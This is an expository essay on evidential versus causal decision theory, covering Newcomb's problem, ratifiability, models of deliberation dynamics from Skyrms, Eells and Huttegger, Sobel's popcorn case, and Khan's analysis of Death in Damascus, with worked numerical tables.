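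Both acts are ratifiable here, so an agent needs another rule to choose between them. The blog post *Back to ratificationism?* describes two. One is to choose the ratifiable act with the highest expected utility, and the other is to choose the ratifiable act with the highest expected utility conditional on being chosen. If expected utility means U, the first rule selects act 1 at the starting probabilities, and the second selects act 2. Neither rule helps when no act is ratifiable, as in Death in Damascus, where a man tries to avoid Death, who has predicted which city he will go to.

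Skyrms proves that an agent must already be certain of choosing a ratifiable act if she knows that she will get some information, update on it and then maximize U, and knows which act she will choose in each case, including when acts tie. The act she chooses has the highest U on each piece of information that would lead her to choose it. It therefore also has the highest U given only that one of those pieces arrives, which for her is equivalent to learning that she will choose the act. Only two-boxing is ratifiable in Newcomb's problem, so she is certain from the start that she will take both boxes. V for one-boxing is then undefined, so it can't conflict with U. But the proof assumes that she maximizes U, so it gives someone who maximizes V no reason to take both boxes.

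### Is there a decision to make?

Jeffrey eventually stopped looking for a rule that would give the two-box answer. In *Decision*, he argues that Newcomb problems are not properly posed as decision problems, because they specify too many probabilities. If you know how probable the million is given each act, and also how probable each act is given the million, you can work out how likely you are to take one box:

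P(A1) / P(A2) = [P(A1 | M) × P(M | A2)] / [P(A2 | M) × P(M | A1)]

Let P(M | A1) be 0.9 and P(M | A2) be 0.1, and suppose that 90 percent of people who find the million take one box. The ratio of P(A1) to P(A2) is then 1, so you have an even chance of taking one box before you deliberate. But deliberation is supposed to end with the probability of one act close to 1, which requires at least one of these three figures to change.

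In an ordinary decision, Jeffrey says, as a student becomes more certain that she will study, her probability of passing given that she studies stays the same, while her probability of having studied given that she passes goes up. Jeffrey calls this *rigidity* and proposes it as the sign that she regards studying as promoting a pass, and not the other way around. In a Newcomb problem, the probabilities that stay constant are conditional on the hidden common cause. For the smoker who believes Fisher's hypothesis, the overall probability of continuing starts at 0.62. However long she thinks, it can never go below 0.5, the probability given the good form of the gene, or above 0.9, the probability given the bad form. In Jeffrey's view, she is trying to find out what her genes have already committed her to, rather than choosing between smoking and quitting.

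The two-box problem seems different, since you can plainly take either one box or both. But if you can, Jeffrey argues, you can't also think that something in your past has fixed your chance of doing each. He compares Newcomb problems to M. C. Escher's drawing of a staircase that climbs all the way back to where it started, in which each step looks possible but the whole is not. If he is right, Newcomb problems are not counterexamples to evidential decision theory, because nobody ever has to decide one. *Subjective Probability*, a review of Jeffrey's last book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, confirms that at the very end of the book he renounced much of what he had said about the problem for many years.

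Joyce answers that Jeffrey underestimates the evidence an agent can create by making up her mind. Her beliefs about what she is about to do are closely tied to the immediate causes of her doing it, so this evidence can outweigh any correlation she knew about beforehand. A participant may have an even chance of taking one box according to the statistics, but once she has resolved to take both, she has much better evidence about what she will do. She can be nearly certain of taking both boxes and still regard the choice as free. Joyce concludes that Newcomb problems are real decisions and that evidential decision theory gets them wrong.

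This seems right about the boxes, where a resolution is very likely to succeed. It also removes the excess information that Jeffrey complained of. If the participant's probability of taking one box falls to 0.01 while P(M | A1) and P(M | A2) stay at 0.9 and 0.1, her probability of taking one box given the million falls from 0.9 to about 0.08, without contradiction. Jeffrey could reply that by keeping P(M | A1) and P(M | A2) fixed, she is treating her choice as a cause of the million, which she knows it isn't. That reply depends on his account of causal belief, which Joyce rejects. Jeffrey's position is more plausible for smokers, many of whom have resolved to quit before and know that a resolution can be weak evidence of what they will do.

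## Does an evidentialist who keeps deliberating reach the causal answer?

If making up her mind gives an agent evidence, as Joyce holds, then what she knows about herself changes while she deliberates. Eells assumed that the agent knows her beliefs and desires, and Jeffrey relied on the ones she will have once she finishes deliberating. Neither explained in his original argument how she gets from one set to the other. Suppose she notices that V favors one box. She becomes more confident that she will take one box, and this gives her evidence about the million, which may change V. Huttegger considers the neglect of this process the most glaring gap in both arguments.

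A model of *deliberation dynamics* describes how an agent's probabilities for her own acts and for states change while she deliberates. Skyrms proposed one for Newcomb's problem in 1982 and developed it in a book two years later. He granted Eells's and Jeffrey's assumptions about self-knowledge and found that an evidentialist could still fail to reach the two-box answer.

### Almost sure of one box

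Let x be the agent's probability that she will take both boxes. Skyrms's model has two rules:

1. x rises while V(A2) is greater than V(A1), falls while it is smaller, and stays put when they are equal.
2. The gap between P(M | A1) and P(M | A2) depends on x, and shrinks smoothly to zero as x approaches 0 or 1.

The first rule suits an agent who treats the acts' current values as her best estimate of their final values. The second expresses the idea behind the metatickle, since someone who is nearly certain what she will do has little left to learn from doing it. With the usual payoffs, the V of taking one box exceeds the V of taking both by $1,000,000 times the gap, minus $1,000.

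Suppose the gap is 3.2x(1 − x), which gives the familiar 0.8 when she is evenly divided.

| x, her probability of taking both | Gap | Act that V favors | What happens to x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0003 | Both boxes, by $680 | Rises |
| 0.0003 | 0.001 | Neither | Stays put |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | One box, by $799,000 | Falls |
| 0.999 | 0.003 | One box, by about $2,200 | Falls |
| 0.9999 | 0.0003 | Both boxes, by $680 | Rises |

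An undecided agent moves toward taking one box until x, her probability of taking both, is about 0.0003. She stays there because, after a small change in either direction, the act with the higher V is the one that moves her back. The two acts also have equal V near x = 0.9997, but there any small change grows. An agent who starts above that point becomes certain of taking both boxes, while one who starts below it, even at 99.9 percent, ends up almost certain of taking one. Skyrms described the agent who gets stuck near 0.0003 as "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts". Since the acts have equal V there, she may take either, whereas causal decision theory rules out taking one box.

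### Eells's deadline

Eells (1984), in *Metatickles and the dynamics of deliberation*, answered with a different model. His agent calculates V, leans toward an act, recalculates in light of that leaning, and repeats this until nothing changes. Eells kept the second rule but dropped the first, and added that an agent may feel some urgency to act, which makes her avoid indecision late in deliberation. He expected x to be very close to 0 or 1 when she chooses. At such values the gap would be too small for V to favor one box, so he concluded that she would take both.

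Huttegger objects that urgency is not part of evidential decision theory. Two people with the same beliefs and the same preferences over outcomes could differ in how much they procrastinate, and on Eells's account this could affect what they should choose. Eells had therefore developed a new theory, although the aim was to show that evidential decision theory itself gives the causal answer.

Huttegger also doubts that urgency would lead to two boxes rather than one. An agent stuck at 0.0003 is 99.97 percent sure that she will take one box, and she would presumably do so if her time ran out. At 0.0001 she does have a reason to switch, worth $680, but small steps toward two boxes would bring her back to where one box has the higher V, so she would have to jump from one end of the range to the other. Khan describes Eells's approach as discontinuous, which would allow a jump, but a deadline alone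 gives her no reason to jump toward two boxes.

### Letting the gap close by itself

Huttegger keeps Skyrms's first rule and replaces the second. In Skyrms's model, the agent stops deliberating as soon as the two acts have equal value, even though she still regards her choice as evidence about the million. Huttegger sees no reason for her to stop there, because while the correlation remains, further reflection on her own attitudes might tell her something relevant.

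He therefore treats x, P(M | A1) and P(M | A2) as three separate quantities. The two conditional probabilities move toward each other during deliberation, whatever the value of x, and once they are equal they stay equal. Suppose x starts at 0.5, the conditional probabilities start at 0.9 and 0.1, and each round of reflection halves the gap between them. After nine rounds the gap is about 0.0016, so V is still higher for taking one box and x is still falling. After ten rounds the gap is about 0.0008, so V is about $219 higher for taking both boxes and x starts to rise. Because the gap never widens, x keeps rising to 1.

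Other starting points lead to the same choice. If the gap is already below 0.001, x rises from the start, and if it is larger, x may fall for a while before rising. The only exceptions are extreme cases, such as an agent who starts out certain that she will take one box. The agent's final belief about the million depends on the details. If the conditional probabilities always add up to 1, they meet at 0.5. Huttegger also describes a version in which she becomes certain that the opaque box is empty, but she takes both boxes in either case.

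### How much does the model assume?

Most of the result comes from the assumption that the gap closes, because V equals U once it has closed. Huttegger adds a proof that an early leaning toward one box need not trap the agent. This answers Skyrms well, since his agent gets stuck only because her evidence about the million depends on how sure she is of her choice. But the proof doesn't explain why reflection should remove the correlation.

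Deliberation sometimes can't lead an evidentialist to the causal answer. An agent who is certain that the predictor is right gives zero probability to taking both boxes and finding the million. As with Skyrms's nice demon, coherence keeps that probability at zero as she deliberates. So the difference between the probability of the million given one-boxing and its probability given two-boxing stays at 1 for as long as she regards both acts as possible.

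Another difficulty is that the agent may foresee where her deliberation will lead. Skyrms notes that a coherent agent's probability today must equal the probability she expects to have later. Huttegger assumes that his agent expects the gap to have closed by the end of her deliberation. If she also knows that she maximizes V, she can work out that she will take both boxes, so x should be close to 1 before she starts. She still makes the choice that causal decision theory recommends, but x can rise gradually from 0.5 only if she doesn't foresee this outcome.

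Huttegger doesn't claim that the gap always closes. Deliberation can repeat itself without producing new information, and an agent who lacks integrity, in his sense, believes that hidden factors influence her choice. But the gap only has to fall below 0.001, not vanish, before she makes up her mind, so the outcome can depend on how fast it closes compared with how fast x changes. If reflection could reduce the gap only to 0.01, V would still favor one box by $9,000.

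Slips can keep the gap open even if she understands perfectly how she decides. She can use what she knows about her deliberation to predict what she will choose, but not what might make her act against that choice. Eells and the philosopher Elliott Sober argued in 1986 that she should regard the direction of a slip as random with respect to the outcome. They said decision theory would not be appropriate for her problem if she thought that something would force her act to match the state whatever she decided. Armendt (1988), in *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory*, replies that this covers only extreme cases, because slips can be correlated with the state even when her decision nearly always determines what she does. He seems right about Newcomb's problem, where a very small correlation is enough to change what V favors.

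Frank Ramsey, a founder of subjective probability theory, held a stronger view, on which your present choice is never evidence, for you, about the past. The evidential and causal answers would then agree at once, because the predictor has already acted. Huttegger claims less, because his agent has to reach this independence by reflection and may fail. He adds that failure should worry a causal decision theorist too. She will still take both boxes, but she "may choose correctly for the wrong reasons," because she must believe that something other than her beliefs and desires helps to determine what she does.

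### Popcorn

Closing the gap is enough in Newcomb's problem because taking both boxes is better whether or not the million is there. Sobel argued that it is not enough when neither act dominates the other. In his example, a man in a cinema wants popcorn but is nearly sure the vendor has sold out. He believes that the word POPCORN flashes on the screen, too briefly to notice, if and only if there is popcorn to buy. He thinks he is highly suggestible, and expects to go to the lobby if and only if the signal influences him.

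Sobel gives no exact figures, but these fit his description. The man's probability of going is 0.04, his probability that there is popcorn is 0.05, and his probability of popcorn given that he goes is 0.95, so his probability of popcorn given that he stays is 0.0125. Going is worth 10 if there is popcorn and −10 if there is none. Staying is worth −2 if there is popcorn and 0 if there is none.

| Quantity | Probability of popcorn | Going | Staying |
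|---|---|---|---|
| V at the start | 0.95 if he goes, 0.0125 if he stays | 9 | −0.025 |
| U at the start | 0.05 | −9 | −0.1 |
| V and U after deliberation, according to Sobel | About 0.95 for either act | 9 | −1.9 |

Sobel thinks the man should obviously stay, since the man is nearly sure there is no popcorn. But V favors going. As the man realizes this, he becomes more confident that he will go, and therefore more confident that there is popcorn. Sobel grants that the correlation may eventually disappear, as Eells maintained, but by then the man thinks popcorn is likely whatever he does, so V still favors going.

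Jeffrey's ratifiability test gives the same answer on assumptions that Sobel finds natural. If the man decided to go and something such as a stroke stopped him, he would learn nothing about the popcorn from being stopped. Its probability would be about 0.95 either way, so going is ratifiable. If he decided to stay and then found himself walking to the lobby, he would suspect that the signal had worked on him. Given a decision to stay, V is therefore about 9 for going and close to 0 for staying, so staying is not ratifiable. On Skyrms's causal definition, both acts are ratifiable. Staying qualifies because, if he supposes that he stays, the probability of popcorn is 0.0125, and U is −9.75 for going and −0.025 for staying.

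Sobel's verdict depends on using the probabilities the man had at the start. U favors going whenever the probability of popcorn is above about 0.45, so U and V agree by the end of the deliberation Sobel describes. *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory* (Fusco 2025) proves a related result for versions of causal decision theory that use counterfactuals. Once an agent updates on her own act, her probability that the state would result from it equals the evidential probability. Armendt, who defends causal decision theory, says that an agent who learns something before choosing should use it. If the man really had learned that popcorn was likely, both theories would recommend going to the lobby.

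But it is hard to see how he could have learned this. He became more confident of going because he calculated V, and he would have made the same calculation with or without a signal. If he realizes this, his inclination to go is no longer evidence of popcorn. His probability for popcorn should then return to about 0.05 conditional on either act, so staying has the higher V. Sobel assumes that the two conditional probabilities converge near 1, but self-knowledge seems to bring both close to 0.05.

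Sobel mentions another version, in which the manager reliably predicts the man's behavior and stocks popcorn accordingly. This partly avoids the reply, because the manager could also foresee the man's calculation, and going as a result of that calculation might still be evidence of popcorn. But then a man who knows that he maximizes V has little reason to start with only a 4 percent probability of going.

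In *The Popcorn Problem* (1989), Eells denied that the case was a counterexample to evidential decision theory or to his account of deliberation. In *Non-dominance, third person and non-action newcomb problems, and metatickles* (1991), Sobel continued to hold that ideal V-maximizers and ideal U-maximizers would act differently in some problems without a dominant act. He added that they would also hope for different things when someone else is choosing, or when nobody is. He thought this mattered if a good theory of choice should fit with a good theory of what to want.

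### Death in Damascus

Khan tests Huttegger's model on Death in Damascus, another problem without a dominant act. Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced it in 1978, and Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, notes that Skyrms's 1982 "mean demon" example has the same form. In Khan's version, Death tells Tereza in Damascus that he is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay or flee to Aleppo, and Death has already predicted which city she will be in and chosen to go there. Surviving is worth 10, and fleeing reduces her payoff by 1.

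| Tereza's choice | Value if Death goes to Damascus | Value if Death goes to Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| She stays | 0 | 10 |
| She flees | 9 | −1 |

If Death is right 99 times in 100, V is 0.1 for staying and −0.9 for fleeing. An evidentialist stays, because she expects to die in either city and would rather not pay for the journey. A causal decision theorist has more trouble, because the more confident she is of staying, the more likely she thinks it is that Death will be in Damascus, and the better fleeing looks. Likewise, the more confident she is of fleeing, the better staying looks.

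Joyce's version of causal deliberation ends when the two acts have equal U, where the agent's probability that Death is in Aleppo is 0.45. If she has a suitable chance device, she can use it to flee with the matching probability. Khan gives that probability as 0.474, but with these payoffs and a 99 percent reliable Death it is about 0.449. Khan's argument works with either figure.

An evidentialist would agree only if her deliberation ended at this mixture. Let *a* be the probability that Death is in Aleppo given that she stays, and *b* the probability that he is there given that she flees. Then V(stay) is 10*a* and V(flee) is 9 − 10*b*, so she is indifferent when *a* + *b* = 0.9. Khan calls the set of these points the *plane of indifference*, in a cube whose dimensions are *a*, *b* and her probability of fleeing. V is higher for staying when the sum is above 0.9 and for fleeing when it is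 below.

Huttegger's process closes the gap between *a* and *b*, but the ranking of the acts depends on the sum of *a* and *b*. Khan argues that the two probabilities should meet at their average, because both reflect Death's reliability and neither deserves more weight. If they do, the sum never changes. Tereza starts at 0.01 and 0.99, ends at 0.5 and 0.5, and prefers staying by exactly 1 throughout. If Death were 95 percent reliable about people who stay but only 80 percent reliable about people who flee, the sum would be 0.85, and she would end up certain of fleeing. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, the ranking depends on the gap, so closing it is enough to reverse the ranking.

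If *a* and *b* meet at their average, Tereza can end with the causal mixture only if she starts with exactly that mixture's probability of fleeing and *a* and *b* add up to 0.9. Deliberation then contributes nothing to her choice. If *a* and *b* can meet elsewhere, they must reach 0.45 exactly when her probability of fleeing matches the causal mixture's. She becomes certain of one act if they meet above or below 0.45, and ends with a different mixture if they meet at 0.45 at any other moment. Khan concludes that agreement under such conditions "appears forced".

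Her comparison is somewhat uneven, however, because the causal deliberator reaches the mixture by still treating her leanings as evidence about where Death will be, while reflection has removed that evidence for the evidentialist. Huttegger himself asks whether a causal deliberator would also reach independence. If she did, and her conditional probabilities also met at 0.5, U would be 5 for staying and 4 for fleeing, so she too would stay in Damascus. The two theories would then agree. But both agents would be certain of staying while giving Death an even chance of being in Aleppo, although they began by believing he would be right 99 times in 100.
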